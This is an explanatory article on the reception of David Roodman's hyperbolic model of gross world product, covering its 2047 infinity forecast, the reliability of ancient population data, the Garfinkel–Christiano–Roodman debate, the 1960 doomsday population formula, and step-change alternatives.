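# How economists have received David Roodman's hyperbolic growth model

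## Roodman's model and what it predicts

David Roodman's hyperbolic growth model is a statistical description of the world economy over the last 12,000 years. It tracks gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Roodman released it in June 2020 while working at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its best-known result is that GWP reaches infinity in 2047 on the median path of the fitted model. Roodman does not take the infinity literally. Economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether the curve is useful for understanding growth in this century.

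The technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), presents the model as an "outside view", a forecast made from the broad statistical record without considering particular causes. It challenges the usual inside view, which suggests that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less because population growth is slowing, income per person in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and countries that are growing faster are mostly catching up.

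### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

An economy that grows exponentially has a constant percentage growth rate. At 2% a year it doubles every 35 years, however large it gets. Under hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises as the economy gets bigger. Roodman's basic equation is

growth rate = s × (size)^B

where s is a constant and the exponent B sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. If B is zero, size drops out and growth is exponential. If B is one, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Two raised to the power 0.55 is about 1.46, so each doubling of GWP multiplies the growth rate by 1.46.

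Any B above zero sends the curve to infinity at a finite date. To see why, take the quantity 1/(size)^B. Under Roodman's equation it shrinks by the same amount, s × B, every year, and something that shrinks at a steady pace hits zero on a definite day. On that day size is infinite. Dividing the starting value by the yearly decrease gives the waiting time:

years to infinity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

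In the model, an economy that starts at 2% growth with B at 0.55 reaches infinite output in about 91 years. The first doubling takes 29 years, the second 20, and the third 13. After ten doublings, the economy is about a thousand times its original size and about two years remain before output becomes infinite.

### The data and the random shocks

Roodman's preferred series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 each, a conventional figure for subsistence, for a GWP of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. Most of the population figures before 1500 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and the income figures are based mainly on the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. The oldest entries are educated guesses, which critics have emphasized. The growth rates in the last column below are simple averages calculated from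 Roodman's figures.

| Year | Population (millions) | GWP per person (1990 $) | GWP (billion 1990 $) | Average growth since previous row (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 | – |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78.4 | 0.04 |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 | 0.04 |
| 1700 | 603 | 658 | 397 | 0.17 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | 0.5 |
| 1870 | 1,276 | 884 | 1,128 | 0.8 |
| 1913 | 1,793 | 1,543 | 2,767 | 2.1 |
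| 1950 | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 6,077 | 6,057 | 36,806 | 3.9 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 | 3.7 |

Real economies do not follow a smooth curve. The common method of fitting the curve and attaching an independent error to each measured growth rate works badly here, because the first two observations lie 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine. It also leaves out the lasting effects of shocks. A plague changes the size of the economy, and if size drives growth, it changes growth in every later century too.

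Roodman's answer was to borrow from the mathematics of finance, where random shocks arrive at every instant and carry forward. The full model is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

Here Y is GWP and dt is an instant of time. The first term is the hyperbolic equation from above, δ is a constant rate of decay, dW is the random shock and σ sets its size. The square root is there for convenience. It makes 1/Y^B follow a process that financial economists had already solved, so Roodman could calculate the exact odds of reaching infinity by any given date. It also makes the model somewhat rigid, because the same exponent governs both the trend and the shocks. Roodman concedes that the model may overestimate or underestimate how random history has been.

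He also hoped that the shocks would make infinity possible rather than certain, but the fitted model, starting from GWP in 2019, puts the chance of never reaching it at about 1 in 10^69. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language companion post, gives the median date for reaching infinity as 2047, plus or minus 16 years at 95% confidence. That margin reflects imprecision in the fitted parameters but not the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

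The predicted date also depends on the sample. Roodman fitted four versions, starting the series in either 1 million BCE or 10,000 BCE and using either annual or ten-yearly figures after 1950. The median dates range from 2041 to 2073. He "mildly" prefers the version that gives 2047, which starts in 10,000 BCE, well after language evolved, and uses ten-yearly figures. He argues that annual data include short-run swings that return to trend, which lower the estimate of B. The argument is reasonable, but using annual figures with the same start date moves the median to 2073, 26 years later. The finding that growth accelerates holds in all four versions, since each decisively rejects plain exponential growth.

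### Where the model misses

To test the model, Roodman fitted it for each date using only earlier observations, simulated thousands of paths forward, and checked where actual GWP fell among them. When he fitted it to data through 1700, actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. GWP in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though by then the fit included part of the industrial take-off. Since 1990, actual GWP has been at a low percentile four times in a row, though the technical paper dates the low run from 1960. If the model were right, the percentiles would be evenly spread and show no pattern over time. In the preferred fit they pass the test for even spread, though Roodman notes that the sample may be too small for that test to detect a problem. But successive percentiles are correlated (p = 0.007).

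So growth was faster than the model predicts in the nineteenth century and has been slower recently. Roodman reported both misses in the abstract of the 2020 draft. In May 2026 he issued a version as a working paper with a rewritten abstract that omits them, though the body still reports them. The title page is still dated June 2020, and the median predicted year is still 2047.

The recent shortfall in growth would push the forecast date back by two decades or more, according to a rough calculation that is not Roodman's. If infinity is 28 years away in 2019 and B is 0.55, the waiting-time formula implies that the world economy was growing at about 6.5% a year. In fact, GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the formula gives a wait of about 50 years and a date near 2069, outside Roodman's margin of error. Growth in the single year to 2019 was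 2.9%, which would give a date in the early 2080s.

The gap arises because the model's starting point is only the size of the economy in 2019, not how fast it was growing. Its growth rate comes from the 12,000-year curve, so the 2047 date assumes that growth immediately jumps back to that curve. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median date was 2031, and adding the next 19 years of data moved it to 2047.

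### Why size might drive growth, and what changed

A curve that fits is more persuasive if there is a reason for its shape. The standard reason comes from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Kremer starts from the fact that one person's use of an idea does not stop anyone else from using it, and that inventing something costs the same however many people benefit. If each person has the same chance of coming up with something new, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and technology improves at a rate proportional to population.

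Kremer adds Thomas Malthus's assumption that when technology raises incomes above a certain level, population grows until incomes fall back. Better technology therefore leads to a larger population rather than a richer one. More people have more ideas, which raise output and so support still more people. This makes the population growth rate proportional to population, which is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to one. Kremer's estimates of the exponent, from population figures reaching back a million years, range from about 0.9 to 1.4 depending on the sample and the weighting. Roodman uses a different method and data starting in 10,000 BCE, and his estimate for population is 0.56.

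Kremer also had evidence that does not depend on fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several regions off from one another. If more people meant more ideas, the larger regions should have developed more technology, and by 1500 they had. The Old World was the most technologically advanced, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that if size had no effect, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in that order would be 1 in 24. This is suggestive, but four regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size.

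More output then stopped leading to more people. As incomes rose past a certain point, people began to have fewer children, a change known as the demographic transition. Births per woman worldwide fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s, and the growth rate of world population has halved since its peak in 1968. The fuller version of Kremer's model allows for this change by having population growth rise with income at first and later fall. Kremer notes in a footnote that the simple version would produce an infinite population in finite time if not for the transition.

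Roodman's equation tracks only gross world product (GWP), not population, so a change in how families respond to income can appear only as a run of low GWP figures. He defends this on the grounds that societies also spend output on research, equipment and education, not just on supporting more people. He illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling every input except technology doubles output, and doubling technology as well quadruples it. With four times as much to reinvest, the next generation adds four units to each input, where the last added one. Each input rises from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, from 4 units to 36.

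Textbook growth models avoid this spiral by assumption. In Robert Solow's 1950s model, technology and the labor force grow at fixed rates set outside the model, which keeps the rest of the economy growing steadily. Roodman shows that if every input depends on output, the inputs almost always take off or decay rather than grow steadily. His illustrative simulation takes off even though it includes a mild version of the demographic transition, in which better technology shifts spending from having children to educating them. But he set the strength of that shift arbitrarily, so the simulation shows that take-off is possible but not how likely it is.

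### What Roodman makes of the result

Roodman takes an infinity in a model as a sign that the model has been pushed past the conditions where it works, and that something it left out has started to matter. One candidate is the time innovations take to spread. Real ones take years to catch on, but the equations treat each as spreading around the world instantly. These delays rule out infinite output, but output could still grow enormously. Another candidate is behavior, since the model assumes people reinvest a fixed share of output however drastically their circumstances change.

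Of the factors his model omits, Roodman explores natural resources furthest. In one simulation he adds a stock of resources that slowly renews itself and that production depletes. The renewal brings the take-off forward by about a thousand years, but the take-off then drains the stock and output collapses to zero. Roodman hopes this outcome is unrealistic, in part because people would presumably react. The simulation shows that a model of accelerating growth need not end in infinite output, so the absurdity of infinite output is not enough to reject all such models.

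Roodman draws a lesson about instability more than about any date. He suggests that the infinities may really mean that "the human project is intrinsically unstable" and could soar or crash. In the companion post, he adds that if the long-run pattern continues, another economic explosion will come, most plausibly through AI. But he allows that the best model of the past may not be the best model of the future, and that the slower, steadier growth of the last half-century could be permanent or a pause. He is just as guarded about the method in the technical paper, where he writes that studying an outside view does not mean presuming that it should outweigh other views.

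## Whether ancient data can support the curve

For most of the 12,000 years that Roodman's curve covers, nobody counted the world's people or measured its output. In the companion post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman explains that scholars have made rough estimates from evidence such as the censuses of ancient China and Rome. These early figures are the weakest part of the data, but they ought to be the best evidence for settling the debate over the curve. Everyone in that debate agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but they disagree about the time before it. On a hyperbolic curve, growth had already been speeding up for thousands of years, whereas under the step-change hypothesis it sped up in a few separate transitions, such as the Industrial Revolution, with no steady acceleration in between.

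### Where the early figures come from

Most early population figures, including Roodman's, come from McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History*. In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, Newberry (2023) reviewed the main datasets and found that all of them depend on educated guesswork, because genetic and archaeological evidence is too patchy to give a world total. McEvedy and Jones were open about this, joking that they hadn't just pulled their figures out of the sky, or at least "not often". They based their estimates for the period before 10,000 BCE partly on the density of modern gorilla populations.

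Later datasets mostly draw on the atlas, so they provide little independent confirmation. Kremer took most of his figures from it, and Maddison used it extensively for the years before 1500. HYDE, a database of historical population and land use, is essentially the atlas with better recent figures, according to Newberry. HYDE's compilers put the uncertainty at 5% for 1900, 75% for 1 CE and 95% for 10,000 BCE, and these ranges are themselves based partly on judgment.

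The Yale economist Timothy Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, argues that for most countries, the figures before 1500 in McEvedy and Jones's atlas are little more than guesses. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones cite one count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses that began in 1871, yet they give population figures back to 400 BCE. They set Afghanistan's population at half of Iran's in every year before 1900. For 35% of countries, they assume the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. Many of the errors in separate guesses might cancel out in a world total, but they are less likely to cancel when the compilers based one country's figures on another's.

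Guinnane reports that McEvedy and Jones put world population in the year 1 about 100 million below the accepted figure for the year 1000. They defended this estimate partly on the grounds that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they believed population had followed. Anyone who fits a curve to their numbers is therefore partly recovering a shape that McEvedy and Jones already had in mind. This is a problem for Kremer and Roodman, but also for critics who use the same numbers to argue that early growth was exponential.

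Guinnane criticizes studies in economics journals that use the atlas country by country, for example to test whether the potato raised population in the Old World. He is not writing about Roodman, but one of his objections applies directly to GWP estimates. McEvedy and Jones often estimated a population from their impression of what the local economy could support, so using that estimate as evidence about the economy is partly circular.

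The ancient part of the GWP curve is essentially a population curve, because the early income figures add little information of their own. Maddison assumed that income per person was constant and close to subsistence before 1500, and Roodman's series also starts at subsistence. Between 10,000 BCE and 1700, GWP in that series grows about 250-fold and population about 150-fold, while income per person rises by about two-thirds.

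In 1998, the economist Bradford DeLong estimated how population and income per person were related in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, then applied that relationship to Kremer's population figures to work out earlier incomes. Newberry prefers this series because Maddison's approach assumes the answer to most of the question. But DeLong's early incomes still depend on the same population guesses and on a relationship from the industrial era. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, used DeLong's series and found a pattern equivalent to an exponent B of 0.5 to 0.75. Roodman's 0.55 falls in that range, but the agreement is weak support for his estimate because both results depend on much the same population figures.

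### Garfinkel's review

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* applied these doubts to hyperbolic growth itself. Garfinkel is an AI governance researcher, not an academic economist. He posted the review in September 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, where Roodman and others replied at length. He had written nearly all of it before Roodman's paper came out, and he mainly challenged Kremer's claim that the growth rate rises in proportion to size (B = 1).

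Garfinkel tried to trace Kremer's population figures to their origin. As far as he could tell, the figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Garfinkel then fitted an equation of the same form as Roodman's to population alone, with b as the exponent. Using figures up to 1700, he got a confidence interval for b of roughly -0.2 to 0.5. The interval includes zero, so these figures are consistent with exponential growth. Kremer's value of one is well outside the interval, while Roodman's estimate for population, 0.56, is just above it. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against Kremer's version of hyperbolic growth than against Roodman's.

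The answer also depends on how much weight one observation gets. The earliest figures are thousands of years apart, and it makes sense to give more weight to growth rates that cover longer spans. When Garfinkel did this, b was significantly above zero for most of the end dates he tried. But that result came mainly from the interval between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, which roughly matches the beginning of agriculture. Without that interval, b was again not significantly above zero for end dates before about the time of the Industrial Revolution.

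Including the later centuries gives a clearly positive exponent b, but Garfinkel shows that a single increase in the growth rate can produce the same result. If a population did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew at a steady 2% a year, fitting the equation to its history would give a b significantly above zero, because the years with more people are also the years with faster growth. A positive exponent over the whole record therefore shows that growth is faster now than it used to be, but not that it was accelerating all along.

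Garfinkel also looked at newer archaeological series, which he believed economists had not yet analyzed. Researchers build these by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, such as bones and charcoal, from each period, assuming that more people leave more behind. They then adjust the counts because older remains are more likely to have disappeared. Most of the regional graphs show a large, concentrated burst of growth, which the researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming. In many regions, population then levels off or declines. This looks more like a series of steps than a smooth acceleration. During the few thousand years around each burst, population grew about as fast as standard estimates suggest it did between the years 1 and 1500, which leaves less room for acceleration between the two periods.

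This evidence is also weak. Garfinkel worked from published graphs and summary statistics and ran no statistical tests of his own on the radiocarbon data. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the series are almost useless for this question. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had commented on a draft, doubted that the method can track populations that are changing how they live and what they leave behind. He also noted that the bursts come at different times in different places, and that the researchers may be using the burst itself to date "intensive farming". Garfinkel said he did not know whether they were.

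He concluded that the step-change hypothesis is "at least as consistent with the evidence" as a long hyperbolic trend, and that "we are in a state of significant ignorance" about growth before modern times. The evidence supports his claim of ignorance better than it supports any particular reading of the early record, including the one he leans toward.

### How much depends on the year 1

Christiano disagreed with much of the review but provisionally accepted that the figures from the year 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to show acceleration. Christiano's own example shows how much depends on the estimate for the year 1. If population grew fivefold between then and 1700, the same rate would have multiplied it by 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000, over the previous 10,000 years. In Kremer's table, it rises from 4 million to 170 million over that period, or about 42-fold. No reasonable error could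 explain that difference, so growth must have sped up.

If the estimate for the year 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives 2^(10,000/1,500), or about 100-fold. Error could easily account for the difference between 100-fold and 42-fold.

Kremer's figures fall between these cases. In his table, population grows about 2.5-fold from the year 1 to 1500. At that rate, it would have grown about 450-fold over the previous 10,000 years, more than ten times the growth his table shows. The difference looks like good evidence of acceleration, but it depends heavily on the year 1 figure. The rates below are simple calculations that keep Kremer's populations of 4 million in 10,000 BCE and 425 million in 1500, and vary only the year 1 figure.

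| World population in the year 1 (millions) | Average growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE (% a year) | Average growth, 1 to 1500 CE (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0.034 | 0.087 |
| 170 (Kremer) | 0.037 | 0.061 |
| 230 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 265 | 0.042 | 0.031 |

With 230 million people in the year 1, growth is the same in both periods, so there is no acceleration. That is about 35% above Kremer's figure, well within HYDE's 75% uncertainty. The last row assumes no growth in the first millennium by using Kremer's population for the year 1000 as the population in the year 1, and growth then slows after the year 1. McEvedy and Jones's preference for a smoothly rising curve was therefore enough to determine whether this part of the record shows acceleration.

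An error in the other direction would make the acceleration stronger, as the first row shows, so the uncertainty does not favor steps over a curve. But it does make confident readings hard to defend. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, concludes that world population never stagnated, and so never went through a transition out of stagnation. Yet whether it stagnated in the first millennium alone depends on a number that nobody knows to within a third.

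### Roodman's and Christiano's replies

Roodman answered that Garfinkel had spent too much effort on the wrong value of the exponent, B. Growth is hyperbolic for any B above zero, so rejecting B = 1 does not rule out hyperbolic growth. He suggested that a review focused on B = 1 should be titled "Was Kremer (1993) wrong?" Garfinkel accepted the criticism. He had used B = 1 partly because it differs enough from exponential growth that a rough graph can give some indication of which is right. The radiocarbon graphs are much less useful for distinguishing B = 0.5 from B = 0.

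Roodman also objected that nobody can judge whether a curve fits without saying what kind of errors to expect. Any curve fits any data if the analyst calls whatever is left over "error", and Roodman's example was the Manhattan skyline. Testing the fit properly means checking whether the errors look random. If a fitted curve levels off in 1950 while population keeps climbing, every later error has the same sign, which suggests the curve is wrong. Roodman credits Kremer with making such checks and says they are missing from Garfinkel's example of an imaginary history with one jump in growth.

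This point about Garfinkel's methods is fair, but Roodman's model also does poorly by the same standard because its errors are correlated over time. Roodman acknowledged that growth may be "best seen as episodic", citing his model's difficulty predicting output in 1820 from earlier data. He also called the radiocarbon research his favorite part of the review.

When pressed for a definite test, Garfinkel said that if the data were accurate, he would count them as consistent with hyperbolic growth only if the exponent fitted to population from 5000 BCE to 1700 was not significantly below 0.5. His earlier interval ends at roughly 0.5, so the result would be borderline. He had used ordinary random errors instead of Roodman's more careful treatment of shocks, and he acknowledged that the better method might change the answer. But he said he would give little weight to any result from such poor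 data that depended on the choice of method. A better treatment of shocks cannot replace missing population data, and Roodman had also conceded that the data are so bad that "fancy math" may offer no more insight than verbal argument.

Christiano was more willing to defend the curve, mostly without relying on the ancient data. The economist Robin Hanson offers the neatest version of the step-change hypothesis, describing history as three periods of exponential growth, for foraging, farming and industry. His model has more adjustable parameters than Roodman's equation, which helps it fit almost any data, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Christiano also thought people take the three-period model seriously mainly because of a folk sense that there were distinct revolutions, which may be no more reliable than the population guesses.

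Christiano's stronger argument concerns the centuries after 1500, where the data are better. In Roodman's series, growth rises in stages between 1700 and 1913, which does not fit well with a single jump from one steady rate to another. Christiano regarded the farming era before 1500 as only about a third of the relevant evidence, so discarding it would make him less certain but would not change his mind.

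Garfinkel replied that there is no reason to expect a clean switch between two exponentials when a transition lasts a few hundred years and spreads unevenly from country to country. He added that population figures for much of the world are guesses until 1800, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave Europe and China a one-time boost. He also thought that the later centuries could not test Kremer's explanation of growth, since every theory of the Industrial Revolution predicts that growth rose during it. Kremer's theory differs by predicting that growth was already rising long before.

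This answer keeps the step-change hypothesis viable but makes it harder to test. If the transition can take almost any shape over three centuries, gradual acceleration after 1500 no longer counts against the hypothesis. Christiano similarly complained that adding unspecified complications makes the richer story less compelling. Roodman objected that he knew of no simple set of equations that generates growth in steps. Garfinkel pointed to formal models that do produce a transition, including one in which an industrial sector overtakes farming once technology is advanced enough, though such models show only that a step is possible in theory.

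### Evidence from economic historians

Garfinkel's preference for steps owes a lot to economic historians. He cites Joel Mokyr and Robert Allen, who both describe the Industrial Revolution as a change in how growth worked. He says he knows of no prominent economic historian who sees it as the continuation of an old trend, though he cautions that he is not widely read in the field. In Allen's account, expanding trade raised English wages, and high wages and cheap coal made it worth inventing machines that saved labor. Garfinkel also asks why the breakthrough came in Britain when China had something like 30 times as many people. If more people meant more ideas everywhere, China should have had a large advantage.

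Christiano was not persuaded by the comparison with China. He argued that a few centuries' difference between two regions is small on a scale of 12,000 years, and estimated that the timing of the take-off in Roodman's model varies randomly by around 500 years. In his view, China might have industrialized somewhat later on its own. Garfinkel answered that nearly all economic historians think China was not on course to industrialize. This disagreement is hard to resolve with world totals, because a model of the whole world does not predict which country industrializes first.

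The economic historian Anton Howes, who was asked for his opinion, argued that each new technology or reform gives a boost that eventually runs out, as when every suitable farm has a tractor. Many of these boosts close together look like smooth exponential growth. He added that the size of a boost depends on the size of the industry it affects. A striking improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have raised total output, because most of the economy was farming. Howes did not take a side on the data or discuss Roodman's model, but on his account early GWP could have grown slowly despite a good deal of invention.

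Better evidence is available for England, where wage records go back to the thirteenth century. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin*, estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870. These three economists cite Kremer but not Roodman. They start from the idea that, with a fixed amount of land, more workers means lower wages unless productivity improves. In its simplest form, their equation is

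wage = (1 − α) × A × (land / labor)^α

where A is productivity and α sets how sharply wages fall as the workforce grows. The Black Death, which cut the population suddenly for reasons unrelated to wages, gives them a way to estimate α. Whatever wage changes population cannot explain must then come from productivity.

Between 1300 and 1450, plague halved England's population and wages rose. Then the population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had improved over that period, the same number of workers would have earned more in 1630 than in 1300. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

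A long flat stretch followed by a clear start to growth in 1600 fits the step-change hypothesis better than a trend building over millennia. But growth started two centuries before the usual date for the Industrial Revolution and later increased again, so the change was not a single jump. Bouscasse and colleagues also attribute much of the faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution to steam power and coal, which made land less important in production. That supports Garfinkel's view that growth began to work differently, a change that an equation with one fixed exponent leaves out.

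Roodman's equation, however, describes the whole world, not just England. Even for England, the evidence does not rule out slow growth before 1600. Bouscasse and colleagues say in a footnote that the "glacially slow" productivity growth implied by Kremer's population figures for 1200 to 1500 is within their range of uncertainty. The English data cannot distinguish Kremer's early growth from no growth, even though England's wages and population are among the best-measured economic series for these centuries.

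## Whether past acceleration makes explosive growth more likely

A curve that fits the past well can still fail as a forecast. The best-known case is a hyperbolic curve for world population that reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. That date has passed, and the population is a little over 8 billion.

### The doomsday forecast of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted their curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. All three worked in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Their formula was

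population = 179 billion / (years left until doomsday)^0.99

Because the exponent is so close to one, population roughly doubles each time the time left until doomsday halves. In Roodman's notation, this is hyperbolic growth with B at about 1.01. The fit put doomsday in late 2026, plus or minus 5.5 years, and the typical population estimate was about 7% off the curve. The exact day was a joke, chosen because it was Heinz von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

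The table compares values calculated from the formula with the population figures in Roodman's series.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Roodman's series (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1913 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2019 | 23 | 7.6 |

The formula remained accurate for about three decades after its publication. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to lose accuracy around 1993. The gap between its predictions and the actual population then widened quickly. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that, under the formula, population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

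The margin of error runs until 2032, but the world is far more than a few years behind schedule. When population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, the waiting-time formula with B at 1.01 gave 47 years until population became infinite. At today's growth of about 1%, it gives about a century.

Von Foerster and colleagues had offered two reasons to trust the date. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, so the forecasts seemed to be converging. They also noted that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. That is true in calendar time, but a hyperbolic curve doubles an unlimited number of times in that last 4%. Likewise, the 28 years from 2019 to 2047 in Roodman's forecast are only about 0.2% as long as the period his data cover, but they contain more growth than that whole period.

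Population growth departed from von Foerster's forecast because people chose to have fewer children, which Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, objects to treating it as a failed prediction. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), he argues that the forecast was tongue-in-cheek and that its real purpose was to show that people should act on population growth before nature did. The 1960 paper partly supports him. It predicts doomsday only if population keeps growing as it had for two millennia, and it ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat" that would hold families to just above two children. But von Foerster and colleagues discussed taxes and legislation as ways to reach that family size, and expected it to be extraordinarily difficult. Family size fell most of the way to that level without a worldwide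 control mechanism, and nothing in the fitted curve indicated that it would.

### What the failure means for GWP

The failure of the population forecast does not refute the GWP forecast, because output can keep growing after population growth slows. In 2020, six years before the doomsday date, Roodman wrote in the companion post for Open Philanthropy that total economic activity had not slowed as much as population growth, partly because poorer countries such as China were catching up. He added that earlier slowdowns had each ended in a burst of innovation.

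Population growth has since departed from the hyperbolic curve, which weakens the case for explosive growth in gross world product (GWP). The population and GWP forecasts share much of their evidence, because the GWP series is mostly a population series until 1700.

Roodman's own results show that the method can barely detect a break of this kind. He fitted his model to population data through 2019, which include half a century of falling growth rates, and the median date for an infinite population was 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. By contrast, the United Nations' high projection has population growth slowing to 0.7% a year by 2100. The model treats the fall in fertility as a series of unfavorable random shocks, which delay the explosion without preventing it.

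The model does even worse when fitted to world income per person, giving an exponent of 1.7 and a median simulated path that explodes by 6600 BCE. Roodman argues that the model suits GWP better than it suits either component because GWP better measures a society's capacity to innovate. He may be right, but GWP is population multiplied by income per person, and it is uncomfortable that the model doesn't give a believable forecast for either.

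A singularity date in this century also does not require a law that holds for 12,000 years. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko refitted population figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that growth was exponential at first, with population doubling about every 2,100 years, then gradually sped up, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. Extrapolating the growth since 1700 gives an infinite population in 2030, close to the date predicted in 1960. Three centuries of acceleration are enough to produce this forecast, so it is not evidence of whether growth accelerated earlier.

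### If growth came in steps

The main alternative to a single curve is Hanson's model of three periods of exponential growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) models world output over two million years by combining one exponential trend for each period. The simplest version adds the trends together. All of them are present from the start, but the faster ones begin so small that they take a very long time to matter.

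A made-up example shows how this produces a jump. Suppose one activity makes up a millionth of the economy and grows at 2% a year, while everything else grows at 0.05%. For more than 450 years the fast activity remains below 1% of the economy, and total growth stays at about 0.05%. After roughly 700 years it is half the economy, and total growth then continues to rise toward 2%, though the growth rate of each part has stayed the same throughout.

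Hanson then concluded that if the next transition resembled the earlier ones, the world economy could enter a period within the next century in which output doubles every two weeks or less. Even his "slow" case, a doubling every two years, means growth of 41% a year, above the 30% threshold for explosive growth. At that rate, the economy would become about a million times larger in 40 years.

Hanson's extrapolation relies on only two transitions between three periods, which is little basis for estimating the timing and size of another. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy who is not an economist, defends the extrapolation as a best guess in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, but grants that there is no strong reason to expect the periods to follow a regular pattern. He thinks explosive growth this century would still be plausible if steps replaced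 the smooth curve, though the case for it would be somewhat weaker.

Roodman went further in his reply to Garfinkel's review. He argued that replacing a curve with steps should not by itself lower anyone's estimate of the chance of an explosion. If Hanson's pattern continued, the jump after the next one could come within days and bring a doubling time of seconds, so a series of exponential periods would also end in something like a singularity. Yet in the same reply Roodman put "significant weight" on the possibility that all the jumps are in the past. A history of steps allows for that possibility, but the hyperbolic equation does not, because acceleration is built into it.

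Garfinkel drew the opposite conclusion from Roodman's. He argued that if growth did not accelerate steadily, there is less reason to expect an explosion. A forecaster who sees a hyperbolic trend can expect growth to keep accelerating unless there is a reason for it to stop, but if each past jump had its own causes, such as farming or fossil fuels and organized research, the forecaster needs a reason to expect another. Garfinkel did not rule out such a reason. He agreed with Christiano that the more complicated histories, if true, leave people more ignorant about the future, and he thought people might in fact be that ignorant.

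Christiano's position was closer to this than the length of their argument suggests. He thought that growth speeds up at somewhat random times, and that each doubling of output carries a significant chance of another acceleration. He considered continued acceleration the most likely course, but summed up the historical evidence as "maybe, maybe not". He still regarded that as a large change from the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. It mainly led him to look again at what was happening in technology.

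Counting in doublings, as Christiano does, also increases the weight of recent evidence. In Roodman's series, GWP doubles about 15.5 times between 10,000 BCE and 2019. Nearly four of those doublings, about a quarter of the total, come in the 69 years after 1950, which are less than 1% of the period. With B at 0.55, growth should have risen about fourfold over that time, but it stayed just under 4% a year. Christiano accepted that decades of stagnation should raise the estimated chance of more, though he did not think they were conclusive.

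### How much a small weight can do

Roodman's other argument does not require anyone to believe his model. Forecasters often do better when they combine a detailed view of the case at hand with the record of similar cases, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in the 1970s. Suppose a forecaster mostly expects stagnation but gives Roodman's model a small weight, w. Then

expected output = (1 − w) × ordinary forecast + w × infinity

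The result is infinite if the outside view gets any weight w above zero. Roodman wrote that even a "tiny bit" of the outside view raises the perceived odds of extreme outcomes.

The argument is valid, but the infinite average comes from the one feature of the model that Roodman does not take literally. Any equation that reaches infinity would give the same result, including the one from 1960. Probabilities are more informative. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reports that Roodman's model gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of growth above 30%, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. Suppose that such growth is impossible under every other model. A forecaster who gives Roodman's model a weight of 10% should put the chance of explosive growth at 5% by 2043 and 9% by 2065. With a weight of 1%, those figures fall to 0.5% and 0.9%.

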